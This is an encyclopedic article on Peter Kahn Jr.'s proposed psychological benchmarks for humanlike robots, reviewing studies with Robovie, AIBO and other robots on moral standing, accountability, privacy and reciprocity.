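# Peter H. Kahn Jr.'s psychological benchmarks for humanlike robots

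## What Kahn and his colleagues proposed

Psychological benchmarks are a proposed way of judging how humanlike a robot is by how people respond to it, such as whether they blame it or think it deserves decent treatment. Peter H. Kahn Jr., a psychologist at the University of Washington, put the idea forward in 2006 and 2007 with several colleagues, including two roboticists in Japan. Hiroshi Ishiguro of Osaka University built androids, robots that look almost exactly like people, and Takayuki Kanda worked on humanoid robots at the research institute ATR. The proposal belongs to the field of human-robot interaction (HRI).

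The word "benchmark" comes from computer science. The builder of a new database system can download a standard dataset and a set of queries, run them, and compare the results with those of rival systems. In *What is a human?*, Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues (2007) asked what could serve as benchmarks for people trying to build more humanlike robots.

Kahn and his colleagues granted that making robots humanlike is sometimes a poor aim. An assembly-line robot gains nothing from a human shape. An elderly person who needs help getting to the bathroom may not want a humanlike face watching. People may also dislike a robot that looks human but does not behave like one, which is part of what roboticists call the uncanny valley. But communication will often go better if the robot adapts to human ways than if people have to adapt to a computer system, and some people might benefit from a robot's company.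 Their last reason is that people have long wanted to create artificial life, as in the 16th-century stories of the Golem, and want it "benefits or not".

Kahn and colleagues started from a short list of basic categories rather than repeating existing studies of how people treat each other with a robot in place of one of the people. They thought such repetition hopeless as a general plan. The psychological literature of the previous 50 years holds tens of thousands of findings, too many to repeat, and a researcher without some principle for choosing among them has only intuition and luck. People may also come to deal with robots in ways that no existing study covers.

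### From six benchmarks to nine

The first list had six entries. Kahn, Ishiguro and colleagues (2006), in *What is a Human?*, presented autonomy, imitation, intrinsic moral value, moral accountability, privacy and reciprocity at the RO-MAN conference in Hatfield, England. Besides Kahn, Ishiguro and Kanda, the paper had one more author, Batya Friedman, who studies how human values enter into the design of technology. Nathan Freier, Rachel Severson and Jessica Miller joined for the 2007 journal article, and the list gained conventionality, creativity and authenticity of relation. The article draws on Freier's own research for two of the additions, conventionality and authenticity. The full list runs:

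1. Autonomy: whether people come to think of the robot as acting independently.
2. Imitation: how well the robot imitates people, and whether people start to imitate the robot.
3. Intrinsic moral value, or moral standing: whether people think the robot's treatment matters for its own sake.
4. Moral accountability: whether people blame the robot itself for unfair or harmful acts.
5. Privacy: whether people's privacy suffers from what a robot knows about them, even if no human ever sees the information.
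6. Reciprocity: whether people can have real give-and-take with a robot.
7. Conventionality: whether people separate bad manners from moral wrongs in dealings with a robot, as they do among themselves.
8. Creativity: whether people work with a robot as a partner in making something.
9. Authenticity of relation: whether a person can relate to a robot as a "You" and not as a thing to use.

Apart from the robot's skill at imitating, every entry concerns what people think or do.

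### What a robot is and what people take it to be

The emphasis on people follows from a distinction that Kahn and his colleagues drew before proposing any benchmarks. Ontological claims are about what a robot actually is, while psychological claims are about what people take it to be and how they act towards it. Each kind of claim has a strong and a weak version, modelled on the philosopher John Searle's contrast between strong and weak AI.

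Kahn and his colleagues distinguish ontological from psychological claims about a future robot that is virtually humanlike. The strong ontological claim is that the robot has become human. The weak one is that it only seems human and remains an artefact that handles symbols by their form without understanding what they mean. The strong psychological claim is that people would think of the robot as human. The weak one is that they would think of it as a machine, or at least as something other than human.

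The claims combine into four cases, which one invented story can illustrate. A robot has nursed an old woman for ten years. When she dies, her family must decide what to do with the robot.

| | The family believes the robot is human | The family believes it is a machine |
|---|---|---|
| The robot has become human | They ask it where it wants to live, and they are right to ask. | They sell it with the furniture, and they have sold a person. |
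| The robot is only a machine | They ask it where it wants to live, and give up money and time for an appliance. | They sell it with the furniture, and nobody has suffered a wrong. |

A researcher who watched the relatives ask the robot where it wanted to live could not tell from this whether it had become human. Passing a psychological benchmark therefore shows only that people treat the robot as human. Failing one doesn't show that it isn't human, since a family could mistake a person for a machine and sell them.

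Kahn and colleagues regarded the psychological question as at least as important as the ontological one for how well society functions. People will act on their beliefs about robots long before philosophers agree about machine consciousness, if they ever do. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) extends the point to human morals, suggesting that robots that break a norm, or merely signal that they would, can weaken it among the people around them much as human offenders can, "regardless of their actual agentic status". The paper presents this as a belief based on earlier work about blame and persuasion, not as a measured effect.

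In each of the four cases, people hold a belief about the robot "and act accordingly", but people's conduct toward a robot may not match what they believe about it. *Android Science*, a Scientific American profile of Ishiguro, describes experiments in which people talked with his android Repliee. When they paused to think, they looked away from it, just as they looked away from human partners. People can do this without believing that Repliee is a woman. A benchmark study can therefore produce different results depending on whether researchers ask people what they think or watch what they do.

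### What counts as a benchmark

Kahn and colleagues called their definition a first approximation. It has three parts.

Benchmarks are "categories of interaction that capture conceptually fundamental aspects of human life". Walking speed and grip strength don't qualify because they are properties of the robot, not of its interactions with people. Interactions that aren't basic to human life don't qualify either. Privacy does, because people need some of it to form a sense of identity and to trust each other, and because it exists in some form across cultures.

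The benchmarks must also be abstract enough to "resist their identity as a mere psychological instrument", such as a measurement scale. For example, a ten-item questionnaire about how uneasy people feel near a robot's camera would be one way to study privacy, but not the benchmark itself. A better questionnaire could replace it without changing the list of benchmarks.

Finally, the benchmarks must be "capable of being translated into testable empirical propositions". This limits how abstract they can be, because researchers can't use even a deep category to measure success unless they can derive a question or an experiment from it.

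The second and third requirements pull against each other, and Kahn and colleagues explained the balance they wanted with an example from outside robotics.

### Turiel's criterion as the model

The example comes from Elliot Turiel, a developmental psychologist who studied under Lawrence Kohlberg and later disagreed with him. Kohlberg, like Jean Piaget before him, held that young children see all rules in much the same way, as things adults impose. Beginning in the 1970s, Turiel set out to show that even small children distinguish moral rules from conventions, which are largely arbitrary arrangements that help social life run smoothly. For example, people greet each other with a handshake in some places and a bow in others, and either greeting works.

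An interviewer tests the distinction by describing an act to a child and asking a series of questions. Kahn and colleagues illustrated the typical answers with the example of a US school where pupils must call teachers by their surnames.

| The interviewer's question | Calling a teacher by first name | Starting a fight with a younger child |
|---|---|---|
| Is it all right? | No | No |
| Why not? | "Because that's the way we do things around here" | It is unfair, and the younger child could get hurt |
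| Is it all right if the principal says so? | Yes | No |
| Is it all right at a school in another country that allows it? | Yes | No |

In answer to the first question, the child disapproves of both acts, but for different reasons. Turiel calls these reasons justifications. Conventional justifications appeal to rules, authority or common practice, while moral ones appeal to welfare, justice or rights. The question about the principal tests rule contingency, which is whether the judgment depends on there being a rule. The question about the other country tests generalizability, which is whether the judgment extends to people with different customs.

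Kahn and colleagues considered generalizability a criterion at the right level of abstraction. Turiel took the idea from moral philosophy, where a person who says that torturing prisoners is wrong must normally accept that it is wrong for their own country too. Researchers have since tested it with different questions. Some ask a child whether it would be all right for a child in China to push another child off a swing. Others first tell the child that children in China do this all the time. The second version is harder to pass because the act is described as common practice there. Both questions are instances of the criterion, which would still hold if researchers dropped either one.

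This illustrates levels of abstraction clearly enough, but the criterion is less secure than Kahn and his colleagues made it sound. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Moral/Conventional Distinction*, philosophers had argued for decades over which features mark a judgment as moral without agreeing on any, and Turiel chose a few of the disputed features without settling the argument. His results were still strong. In study after study, most children gave the expected pattern of answers by age four.

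Later studies found exceptions. In 1993 Larry Nucci and Turiel found that Orthodox Jewish children thought some religious rules held whatever an authority said, but did not extend them to other people, so the rules met one of the two criteria but not the other. Daniel Kelly and colleagues (2007) asked about whipping and slavery instead of schoolyard offences, and the answers differed sharply from the moral pattern. Other researchers have criticized that study's methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats the question as open.

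Age is another complication. In *No Fair!*, a recent study of children's ideas of fairness, most 4-year-olds said that an act would still be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, with no reliable difference between acts that broke a moral rule (70%) and acts that broke a convention (64%). *Equal Partners, Prioritized Lives?*, which applies Turiel's distinction to preschoolers' judgments of humans and robots, also describes children of that age as often rigid about conventions. A researcher who wants to know whether a young child thinks insulting a robot is morally wrong should probably not rely on the rule-contingency question alone.

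Richard Shweder and colleagues found in 1987 that Hindus in Bhubaneswar, India, saw a widow's eating fish as a moral offence, although it appeared to harm nobody. Turiel and his collaborators replied that these Hindus believed it did cause harm, because fish would stimulate the widow's sexual appetite, and if she then had sex she would offend her husband's spirit. Their reply implies that people can share a concept of morality and still disagree about cases because they disagree about who gets hurt. Similarly, two people may disagree about whether it is wrong to hit a robot simply because only one of them thinks it can feel the blow.

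### How finished the list is

Kahn and colleagues did not present their nine benchmarks as complete, and they expected to reframe or drop some of them. They named emotion, attachment, cognition and memory as further candidates, and suggested benchmarks for groups as well as for one person with one robot. They were not sure how many benchmarks the field should establish over the following decade, but suggested "Perhaps around 25 to 35?" They thought that too few would lead researchers to pursue too narrow a view of human-robot interaction, and that a very long list would be a sign that its entries were not abstract enough.

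They also thought they had specified the benchmarks with mixed success. They had argued that autonomy matters as a category but had given no clear direction for assessing it. They thought they had done better with intrinsic moral value. They had noticed that a person may object to smashing a robot only because it is expensive or belongs to someone, and had proposed two ways to separate such reasons from concern for the robot itself.

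Kahn and his colleagues did not set a pass mark for their benchmarks or discuss the lack of one. A database benchmark yields a number, whereas the psychological benchmarks mostly yield a comparison between how people treat a robot and how they treat each other. Kahn and his colleagues did not say how close the two must be, or how to weigh a robot that does well on privacy against one that does well on creativity. In this respect, their list is closer to a research agenda than to what a computer scientist would call a benchmark.

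The benchmarks are also not a test of who counts as a person. Kahn and his colleagues pointed out that a ruthless dictator may fare poorly on intrinsic moral value, privacy, reciprocity and authenticity of relation, and is still a person. They therefore described the benchmarks as "teleological characterizations of what is possible in human existence", meaning that they describe what human life can aim at and sometimes reach. The example fits the rest of the proposal rather awkwardly, because a robot does well on intrinsic moral value if people value it, whereas the dictator presumably does badly because he fails to value other people. But people who fall short on the benchmarks are still people, whether or not the example works.

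### Robots as a way to study people

Kahn and colleagues also intended the benchmarks as a way to learn about human beings. Comparative psychologists study animals partly to learn about our own species from the similarities and differences. HRI researchers could make the same kind of comparison with robots, since the method doesn't require the other party to be alive.

The idea goes back at least to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation. Kahn and colleagues thought earlier work of this kind had focused too narrowly on cognition and had assumed that mental capacities can be studied apart from a body. Ishiguro's android science gives the machine a body. Researchers use an android to test ideas about people, and use what they learn about people to improve the android. In *The uncanny advantage of using androids in cognitive and social science research*,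 MacDorman and Ishiguro (2006) also saw a practical advantage in androids, which an experimenter could potentially control more precisely than any human actor. They added that, according to early results, only very humanlike devices draw out the broad range of responses that people give each other.

In one of Ishiguro's experiments, described in Scientific American, people had to name the colour of a cloth behind a curtain that opened for two seconds. They did not know that the android Repliee was also behind the curtain. When Repliee kept still, 70% of them realised that they had seen a robot, but only 30% did when it made the tiny movements that people make without noticing. Ishiguro did not expect the illusion to last much longer than two seconds, and thought that ten seconds was possible but a whole day was not.

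Most of the nine benchmarks do not require people to mistake a robot for a human. A person can know that a robot is a robot and still confide in it or feel wronged by it. Kahn and his colleagues meant such benchmarks to extend android science into social and moral life, and they gave the example of a walker killed in the woods. Most people would hold a criminal morally responsible for the killing, but few would blame a mountain lion, though some might want to hunt it down so that it could not kill again. People have traditionally held only humans morally accountable. That would change if they came to blame humanoid robots, even partly, whether or not the robots deserved it.

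## Autonomy, moral value and moral accountability

Kahn and his colleagues made autonomy (acting independently), intrinsic moral value or moral standing (mattering for one's own sake) and moral accountability (being open to blame) separate benchmarks. A being can have some of these qualities without the others. A mountain lion, for example, acts on its own, and many people would think it wrong to torture one, for the lion's sake, yet few blame it when it kills a walker.

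Autonomy and accountability are connected because, as Kahn and colleagues pointed out, it is hard to blame anyone who had no choice. If a man's genes or upbringing fully determined that he would steal from the poor, he can answer that he could not have done otherwise. Someone who thinks a robot only carries out its program has the same reason not to blame it.

### Autonomy

Kahn and colleagues took their idea of autonomy from research on moral development. Piaget thought that young children's relationships rest on one-sided respect for authority, and that relationships based on equality and mutual respect emerge in middle childhood. Kohlberg thought that autonomous moral thinking emerges in adolescence, if at all. An autonomous person can resist the influence of a youth gang or an advertisement but still takes other people into account. Some scientists doubt that humans are autonomous, so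 Kahn and colleagues wanted researchers to compare the autonomy people attribute to a robot with the autonomy they attribute to themselves and each other.

Kahn and his colleagues give the example of a talking robot assistant in the home. It asks its owner how a meeting went, then says that it has read the owner's email, that the owner's mother wants a call, and that calling her should come first this evening. The owner might reply that it is not the robot's role to say so. The robot answers that it is programmed to be autonomous and that this is what the owner paid for.

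Kahn and colleagues left open whether the owner would accept the robot's reminder to phone his mother, and the example shows why autonomy is hard to measure. If he phones her, he may simply have found the reminder useful, as he would a calendar alert. If he tells the robot to mind its own business, he seems to be treating it as somebody who can overstep, but this is weak evidence because people also swear at printers.

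### Intrinsic moral value

A person who tells an interviewer that it is not all right to hit a humanoid robot with a baseball bat may be concerned for the robot. They may also be thinking of the angry owner or the cost, or may believe that violence is bad for whoever commits it. These human interests are a confound because they could lead to the same answer as concern for the robot.

The early evidence about AIBO, Sony's robot dog, is hard to interpret partly for this reason. Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003), in *Hardware companions?*, analysed 6,438 postings in online AIBO forums. (A later paper by Kahn's group gives the figure as "over 3,000", perhaps counting only postings about members' relationships with their AIBOs.) When a television programme threw an AIBO in the garbage, one member compared it to burying puppies in a bag. Such reactions were rare. About 60% of the members' comments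 credited AIBO with mental states, but only 12% gave it moral standing. That 12% combines two benchmarks, because it includes both comments that AIBO deserved respect and comments that it could be to blame for something.

Children were more willing to grant moral standing. Gail Melson and colleagues found that 76% of children aged 7 to 15 granted it to AIBO, compared with 86% for a live dog. But some of the questions were about destroying AIBO or throwing it away, and a child might also object to treating an expensive computer that way.

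In 2007, Kahn and colleagues proposed two ways to tell whether people object to harming a robot for its own sake or for its owner's. The first is to ask about a story without people. Rachel Severson and Kahn had asked children about aliens who come to an earth without people and harm its animals and trees, and the children had objected more often than in earlier studies of how children value nature. Researchers could similarly ask whether it is all right for the aliens to shut a robot in a closet for a few years, make it their servant, buy and sell it, or crush it like a used car. No human owner can suffer from any of this, so an objection should concern the robot. The one drawback Kahn and colleagues saw is that the robots in the story exist independently of humans, whereas people build and own actual robots.

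The second remedy is to study cases where caring about the robot requires a sacrifice. In one scenario, a man called Daniel is attached to his household robot. After a burglary, it tells him that it feels traumatised and asks him to stay home every evening for two weeks. Researchers would ask whether people in Daniel's place would give up their evenings as readily for the robot as for a human housemate.

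### The robot in the closet

In *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), Kahn, Kanda and colleagues used the alien method as part of a larger experiment with 90 children, 30 each at ages 9, 12 and 15. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie, a humanoid robot on wheels. Robovie shook hands, explained the coral in an aquarium and asked the child to move a ball out of its way. It also complimented the child's shoes but got their color wrong, calling them orange. Then the two played I Spy, and Robovie asked for a hug. 94% of the children gave it one.

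During the next round of the game, a second experimenter came in and told Robovie to go into the closet because nobody needed it anymore. Robovie objected that this was unfair, since it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot and that this didn't matter to it. Robovie said this hurt its feelings. At the closet door it said, "I'm scared of being in the closet. It's dark in there", but the experimenter put it in anyway.

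A 50-minute interview followed. Kahn and colleagues counted an answer as moral reasoning only if it met three conditions from Turiel's work. The child had to say that putting Robovie in the closet was not all right, say that it would still not be all right in a country where people do this all the time, and give a reason based on Robovie's wellbeing or fairness to Robovie. The interviewer also asked about putting a person or a broom in a closet.

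Of the children, 54% said it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet, compared with 98% for a person and none for a broom. For Robovie, 31% met all three conditions, compared with 74% for a person. The figure for a person is surprisingly low, and Shen (2015), in *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, suggested that the closet was too mild a harm to bring out the children's full moral concern. If so, Robovie's 31% should be compared with 74%, not 100%.

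The other answers varied a great deal with the question:

| Percentage of children who said that... | Age 9 | Age 12 | Age 15 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| it was not all right to put Robovie in the closet | 57 | 70 | 37 | 54 |
| it was not all right to stop Robovie's turn in the game | 70 | 93 | 57 | 73 |
| a person cannot own Robovie | 13 | 20 | 10 | 14 |
| a person cannot sell Robovie | 17 | 12 | 3 | 11 |
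| Robovie should get paid for teaching all day | 50 | 50 | 24 | 42 |
| Robovie should have a vote in US presidential elections | 53 | 27 | 20 | 33 |
| aliens should not keep Robovie in a warehouse for a few years | 87 | 80 | 50 | 72 |
| aliens should not make Robovie their maid and worker | 83 | 77 | 57 | 72 |
| aliens should not sell Robovie | 70 | 73 | 47 | 63 |
| aliens should not crush Robovie | 87 | 93 | 57 | 79 |

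Robovie's script may have raised some of these numbers. Robovie told the children that it was suffering and that its treatment was unfair, the two kinds of reason that counted as moral. The interviewer then repeated its complaint about the game, and 88% of the children agreed. Robovie's pleas also required no sacrifice from the children, unlike the plea to Daniel.

The 15-year-olds gave Robovie less moral standing than the younger children did. On average, they answered 5.6 of 14 moral questions in its favour, compared with 8.3 for 9-year-olds and 8.9 for 12-year-olds. According to Shen, about half of the 15-year-olds averaged only 2.3, while the rest averaged 9.7. Kahn and colleagues had no adult group, so they could not tell whether the decline continues into adulthood or whether teenagers are the most sceptical age group.

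The psychologist Herbert Clark had argued that people treat robots somewhat like characters in a play, becoming involved without believing in them. Kahn and colleagues thought it unlikely that the children were pretending in this way, because they kept to their views through a long interview and behaved consistently with their answers. They also cited Severson's study of a robot dinosaur called Pleo. By their account, asking children directly whether they had to pretend revealed pretence about a stuffed dog but not about Pleo. According to Shen, however, the children in that study reported no more pretence about the stuffed animal than about Pleo, and Severson concluded that the method had probably not triggered pretending at all. On Shen's account, the children were still giving their actual beliefs, but the study had not shown that the question could detect pretending.

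### Why selling Robovie was acceptable for people but not for aliens

Only 11% of the children said a person cannot sell Robovie, but 63% said it was not all right for the aliens to sell it. If both questions measured how much Robovie matters for its own sake, the two percentages should be much closer.

One possible explanation is the wording. The interviewer asked whether a person "can" sell Robovie, which a child might take as a question about the law or about what happens in shops. In the question about the aliens, the interviewer asked whether the sale was "all right". Shen later asked children whether it was all right to own and sell a small commercial robot they had just met, and only 2 of 60 objected. So the more moral wording alone doesn't seem to produce many objections, although Shen's robot was much simpler than Robovie.

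The robots' independence in the alien story probably matters more. Nobody owns Robovie on an earth without people, so the aliens are selling something they have seized, whereas a person who sells Robovie has presumably bought or built it. The aliens have also behaved badly before the question comes, by keeping Robovie in a warehouse and making it their maid.

The children's answers about the closet and the warehouse support this explanation. When people shut Robovie in a closet, 54% of the children objected, and 72% objected when aliens shut it in a warehouse. This gap is far smaller, even though the aliens keep Robovie shut away for years. The children also did not side with Robovie significantly more often on the alien questions as a whole than on the questions about the closet and the game. Taking humans out of the story made the biggest difference on questions about ownership. Researchers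 could test the explanation by asking about aliens who had built the robots themselves.

The 11% is also a poor measure of moral standing, because children evidently accept the sale of things that matter for their own sake. In Shen's study, only about 5% of the children objected to owning and selling a cat or dog, but nearly all thought it morally wrong to hit one.

### Moral accountability

Kahn and colleagues distinguished two kinds of wrong for which people might blame a robot. One is unfairness, as when a robot day-care assistant gives some children more treats than others. The other is harm to people's bodies, property or peace of mind.

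In 1995, Friedman and Millett studied whether people blame computers for errors. They interviewed computer science students about cases such as a medical computer that gave a cancer patient too much radiation because of a computer error. Of the students, 21% consistently held computers morally responsible for such errors.

In *Do people hold a humanoid robot morally accountable*, Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012) had a robot, Robovie, treat 40 undergraduates unfairly. Ackerman describes the procedure in *Study Shows That Humans Attribute Moral Accountability to Robots*. After some small talk, Robovie offered each student $20 for finding at least seven items in a two-minute visual scavenger hunt. The researchers made the game easy enough for everyone to succeed, but Robovie always insisted that the student had found only five. When students protested, it gave answers such as "I'm sorry, but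 I never make mistakes like that". Some students accused it of lying or cheating, according to the University of Washington's *Robots fighting wars could be blamed for mistakes on the battlefield* (2012).

In the interviews afterwards, 65% of the students held Robovie morally accountable to some degree. On average, they blamed it less than they would a human but more than they would a vending machine.

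The rise from 21% to 65% doesn't show that people had become more willing to blame machines. The computer science students judged an accident that was only described to them, while the later students had just lost $20 to a robot that argued with them. The 21% figure also counts only students who consistently held computers responsible, whereas the 65% includes anyone who gave Robovie even a little of the blame.

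Robovie's script again pointed students towards the answer. Time magazine reported that the robot told one student, "I am responsible for making this judgment". *Coding Manual for the Study* (Kahn, Kanda and colleagues, 2013) lists claiming responsibility as part of the wrong the robot was scripted to commit. Students might have blamed the robot less if it had miscounted without claiming responsibility.

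The students did not need to think of Robovie as a person to blame it. They split evenly between those who saw it as technology and those who placed it somewhere between technology and human. Half thought it was conscious, but only about 30% thought it had emotions. About three-quarters said it could be forgiven for a wrong, a larger share than blamed it for this one.

Other researchers have studied what makes people blame a machine. Kneer and Stuart proposed in *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* that people blame AI systems because they think these systems can have guilty states of mind, such as knowingly taking a risk. Lopez-Mobilia (2015) had children watch a humanoid robot destroy a block tower that another child had supposedly built, and predicted that their blame would depend partly on whether the robot seemed to start its actions by itself. A robot's appearance can also affect blame.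 Malle and Scheutz found in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that the pattern of blame for a mechanical-looking robot differed from that for a human, but the pattern for a humanoid robot did not. The results for Robovie may not extend, then, to machines without a human shape.

Kahn and colleagues argued that the laws of armed conflict should factor in the moral accountability of military robots that hurt people. Their experiment gives lawmakers reason to expect that people will blame such robots, whether or not the robots deserve it.

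### The people controlling Robovie

In both experiments, hidden operators controlled Robovie, which researchers call the Wizard of Oz method. In the closet study, two operators in the next room controlled what Robovie said and did.

Most of the children did not suspect that a person was controlling Robovie. At the end of the interview, the interviewer mentioned another child who thought someone at a nearby computer was doing so, and asked whether that child was right. Although the question invited them to agree, 81% said no. This is the closest the closet study came to measuring autonomy, but it covers only a small part of it, because something can lack a hidden operator without being autonomous, as a wind-up toy does. The accountability experiment went further, because students answered questions about free will in Robovie, a vending machine and a human.

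Shen, who had worked on both experiments, objected that no robot of the time could converse as fluently or follow a social situation as well as the Robovie the children met, so their answers might not apply to robots they could own. Kahn and colleagues had explained in the closet paper that they used the method because it let Robovie do things that were beyond the robots of the day but within reach of future ones, and because it gave every child virtually the same session.

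Those are good reasons if the aim is to learn about future robots, but they depend on future robots behaving much as Robovie does when a human operator controls it. People could respond differently to a robot that talks well but makes mistakes no person would make.

### Shen's test with a robot that ran by itself

Shen's own study used RoboMe, a toy robot about a foot tall with an iPhone for a face, which ran on its own software. Shen called it Momo and introduced it to 60 children, half aged 8 or 9 and half aged 14 or 15. Another 60 children met the same face and voice on an iPhone without the body. Momo told a joke and talked about its hobbies, and the version with a body danced. Shen also made sure each child saw Momo fail to understand at least two questions.

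Then a man or woman working with Shen came in and asked Momo how it was. Momo misheard and gave its age. After five failed attempts, the visitor said they were frustrated, hit Momo on the head with a book and left. Momo looked dazed and reported that some of its memory was corrupted. Unlike Robovie, it did not complain of unfairness or hurt feelings.

Shen applied the same three conditions as in the closet study, but also accepted a reference to the victim's emotions as a moral reason. The figures for a person, a pet and a basic phone come from the children who met the robot:

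| Percentage who gave moral reasons against hitting... | Ages 8–9 | Ages 14–15 |
|---|---|---|
| Momo with a robot body | 93 | 43 |
| Momo on an iPhone | 47 | 17 |
| a person | 100 | 97 |
| a cat or dog | 100 | 100 |
| a basic phone | 3 | 0 |

A crude robot that often misunderstood the children therefore drew more moral concern than Robovie had. This holds even when bare references to emotions are left out, which lowers the figures to 77% for the younger group and 30% for the older one. The type of harm probably explains much of the difference, since children take hitting more seriously than unfair treatment or hurt feelings. Even so, the result weakens the suspicion that children care about a robot only when a hidden person makes it speak well. The body also mattered, since far fewer children in both age groups gave moral reasons when Momo was only a face on a phone.

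Children's answers about a basic phone show how large the baseball-bat problem can be. Among the children who met the robot, 70% of the younger group and 47% of the older group said it was not all right to hit the phone, but only one child gave a moral reason on the phone's behalf. A researcher who asked only whether hitting it was all right would have concluded that most 8- and 9-year-olds grant moral standing to a basic phone.

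Many of the teenagers who defended Momo recognised that its feelings came from a program. One 14-year-old said that if "this code is making them feel sad, then they are still sad". Others were unsure whether Momo felt anything but thought its apparent distress was reason enough not to hit it.

As in the closet study, the older children were less concerned about the robot. Their experience with smartphones, robots or computers made no significant difference. In Severson's study of Pleo, which did include adults, 52% of the 10-year-olds gave moral reasons against hitting the dinosaur, but only 12% of the 26 adults did. Those adults had not grown up with social robots, and Severson thought that children who do might keep their view of robots for life.

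## Imitation, privacy, reciprocity, conventionality, creativity and authenticity

Researchers have tested the remaining six benchmarks unevenly. In the 2007 paper, Kahn and his colleagues gave a single photograph as evidence that people imitate robots, while for reciprocity they had 2,360 coded actions by preschool children. Few of the later experiments compared the robot with a human in the same role, so they rarely show how closely people's treatment of robots resembles their treatment of each other.

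### Imitation

For the imitation benchmark, Kahn and colleagues asked whether people believe that a robot imitates actively or passively, and how this compares with their beliefs about human imitation. They also asked whether people will come to imitate humanoid robots, and how that compares with the way people imitate each other.

The contrast between active and passive imitation comes from developmental psychology. James Mark Baldwin argued in 1897 that a child first copies others blindly, then interprets the copied behaviour using what it already knows, and finally attributes its own experience to other people. On this view, a boy who copies his father's frown learns something about frowning and then about his father. A robot could copy the same frown just by adjusting its motors until its face matches a camera image. Kahn and colleagues wanted to know whether people think a robot does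 more than this, but they described no experiment to test it.

They illustrated people's imitation of robots with an episode of *Star Trek: The Next Generation* in which a boy admires the android Data and takes on more and more of his mannerisms. In a real example, while they were showing the robot dog AIBO to a group of elderly people, a camera recorded AIBO opening its mouth and then a woman opening hers. This is weak evidence, because people open their mouths for many reasons. Without a count of how often the woman opened hers while AIBO's was shut, the match could be a coincidence.

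Experiments on conformity give some idea of how far people follow robots, although agreeing with a robot is different from picking up its mannerisms. In Solomon Asch's experiment, many people went along with a group that gave obviously wrong answers. When researchers repeated it with Nao robots, adults conformed only when the right answer was ambiguous.

### Privacy

Kahn and colleagues defined privacy as the ability to control what others learn about oneself and to withdraw from society. They asked whether humanoid robots "in and of themselves" can intrude on privacy, even if no human sees what the robots record.

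Gmail had already raised a similar question. When a subscriber opened an email, Google's system scanned it for keywords that advertisers had supplied and chose matching advertisements, without any person reading the email. Kahn and colleagues considered it an open question whether people felt that this compromised their privacy.

Their other example is a robot that moves around a research laboratory, chats with the staff and becomes their "friend". It tells Fred that it noticed he left early yesterday and asks if he is feeling okay. It also keeps track of people's email and shares what it learns with other robots. If it reported to Fred's boss, it would be partly a surveillance system, and Fred would be objecting to the boss. The benchmark concerns whether Fred minds when only robots have the information.

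That is difficult to test because Fred may suspect that the information will eventually reach his boss. Human interests confound the test, as they do in the baseball-bat example. A researcher would have to convince Fred that no human could ever obtain the robot's records and then see whether he still minded.

*The Robot Who Knew Too Much*, by Leite and Lehman, tested a situation fairly close to this one with 28 children aged 4 to 10. Each child secretly chose two of five cardboard superheroes and shut them in a treasure chest. The figures contained radio tags, and a reader hidden under the table identified the missing pair. The child then carried the chest to a robot called Jimmy. Jimmy told half the children a story about the two characters in the chest, and told the others a story about characters they had already mentioned.

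All the children whose secret Jimmy revealed seem to have noticed. Those aged 7 to 10 reacted more visibly than the younger ones, and girls reacted more negatively than boys. But the children did not rate Jimmy as less likeable afterwards and were no less willing to meet it again.

Their mild reaction may have had little to do with privacy. Leite and Lehman deliberately avoided personal information, and few children have much reason to keep their choice of superhero secret. Jimmy also revealed the choice aloud in front of the experimenter, who had told the child that she wanted to be surprised, so a child who looked upset may have minded the spoiled surprise.

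Children may also voluntarily tell robots a great deal, in which case the robots don't need hidden sensors to learn about them. Leite and Lehman cite a study in which preschoolers who had been asked to keep a secret were as likely to share it with a robot as with an adult.

### Reciprocity

On reciprocity, Kahn and colleagues ask, "Can people engage substantively in reciprocal relationships with humanoids?" They included "substantively" because people already have simple exchanges with robots. A person who plays air hockey against a robot anticipates its next shot, and when a robot holds out its hand, people usually shake it.

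In an earlier study, *Robotic Pets in the Lives of Preschool Children*, Kahn, Friedman and colleagues counted such exchanges. They watched 80 children, aged from almost three to just over six, play with AIBO and with a stuffed dog of about the same size. Coders recorded an attempt at reciprocity when a child seemed to expect the dog to respond in kind. One boy saw AIBO searching for a ball, put the ball in front of it and said, "Kick it!"

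| What the children did | Times with AIBO | Times with the stuffed dog |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted reciprocity | 683 | 180 |
| Showed affection | 294 | 310 |
| Explored its body or abilities | 221 | 150 |
| Startled or backed away | 143 | 1 |
| Treated it roughly | 39 | 184 |
| Made it move or gave it a voice | 20 | 207 |

The children answered questions about the two dogs similarly. On average, 66% credited AIBO with mental states and 64% credited the stuffed dog. For questions about friendship and company, the figures were 76% and 82%. From these answers alone, researchers might have concluded that AIBO was just another toy to pretend with. Kahn and colleagues thought the children's behaviour counted against this, because children who flinch when a robot stands up apparently think it might do something to them.

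The behaviour shows that children notice which dog responds. A child who tells AIBO to kick a ball may have just seen it kick one. A child who wants the stuffed dog to fetch a toy has to hop it across the floor herself, which the coders counted as making the dog move rather than as reciprocity. The gap between 683 and 180 therefore partly reflects what each dog can do. It doesn't show that the children took AIBO's wishes into account, which is closer to what Kahn and colleagues meant by substantive reciprocity.

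They explained that idea with an invented conversation between Sam, who is seven, and a robot called Jessie. Sam wants to play five card draw, but Jessie prefers seven card draw and suggests taking turns. Sam refuses and says he just wants Jessie to do what he wants. Jessie tells him that in that case he can go home. Sam doesn't want to, so he looks for a game they both like, and they settle on go fish.

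Sam finds the solution only because Jessie refuses to give in. Piaget thought that such clashes help children construct a sense of morality, since they have to see a problem from another side and adjust. Kahn and colleagues added that children would have difficulty developing morally if their main relationships were with slaves, because the children would rarely need to adjust to anybody.

But Sam could also have switched Jessie off. Kahn and colleagues worried that reciprocity with robots might take "a strange hybrid unidirectional form", in which the human can control or ignore the robot "with social and moral impunity". Sam risks losing a friend when he quarrels with another child, but if his family owns the robot, he may be able to behave as badly as he likes and still play with it the next morning.

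Some findings from the closet study fit this worry. In the interviews, 81% of the children said they would feel a need to comfort Robovie if it told them it was sad, and 55% said they might go to it for comfort. These answers describe a two-sided relationship. But when Robovie objected to going into the closet, no more than 4% of the children said anything in response. They may have been reluctant to contradict an adult in a strange laboratory, and Kahn and colleagues did not stage the same scene with a person in Robovie's place.

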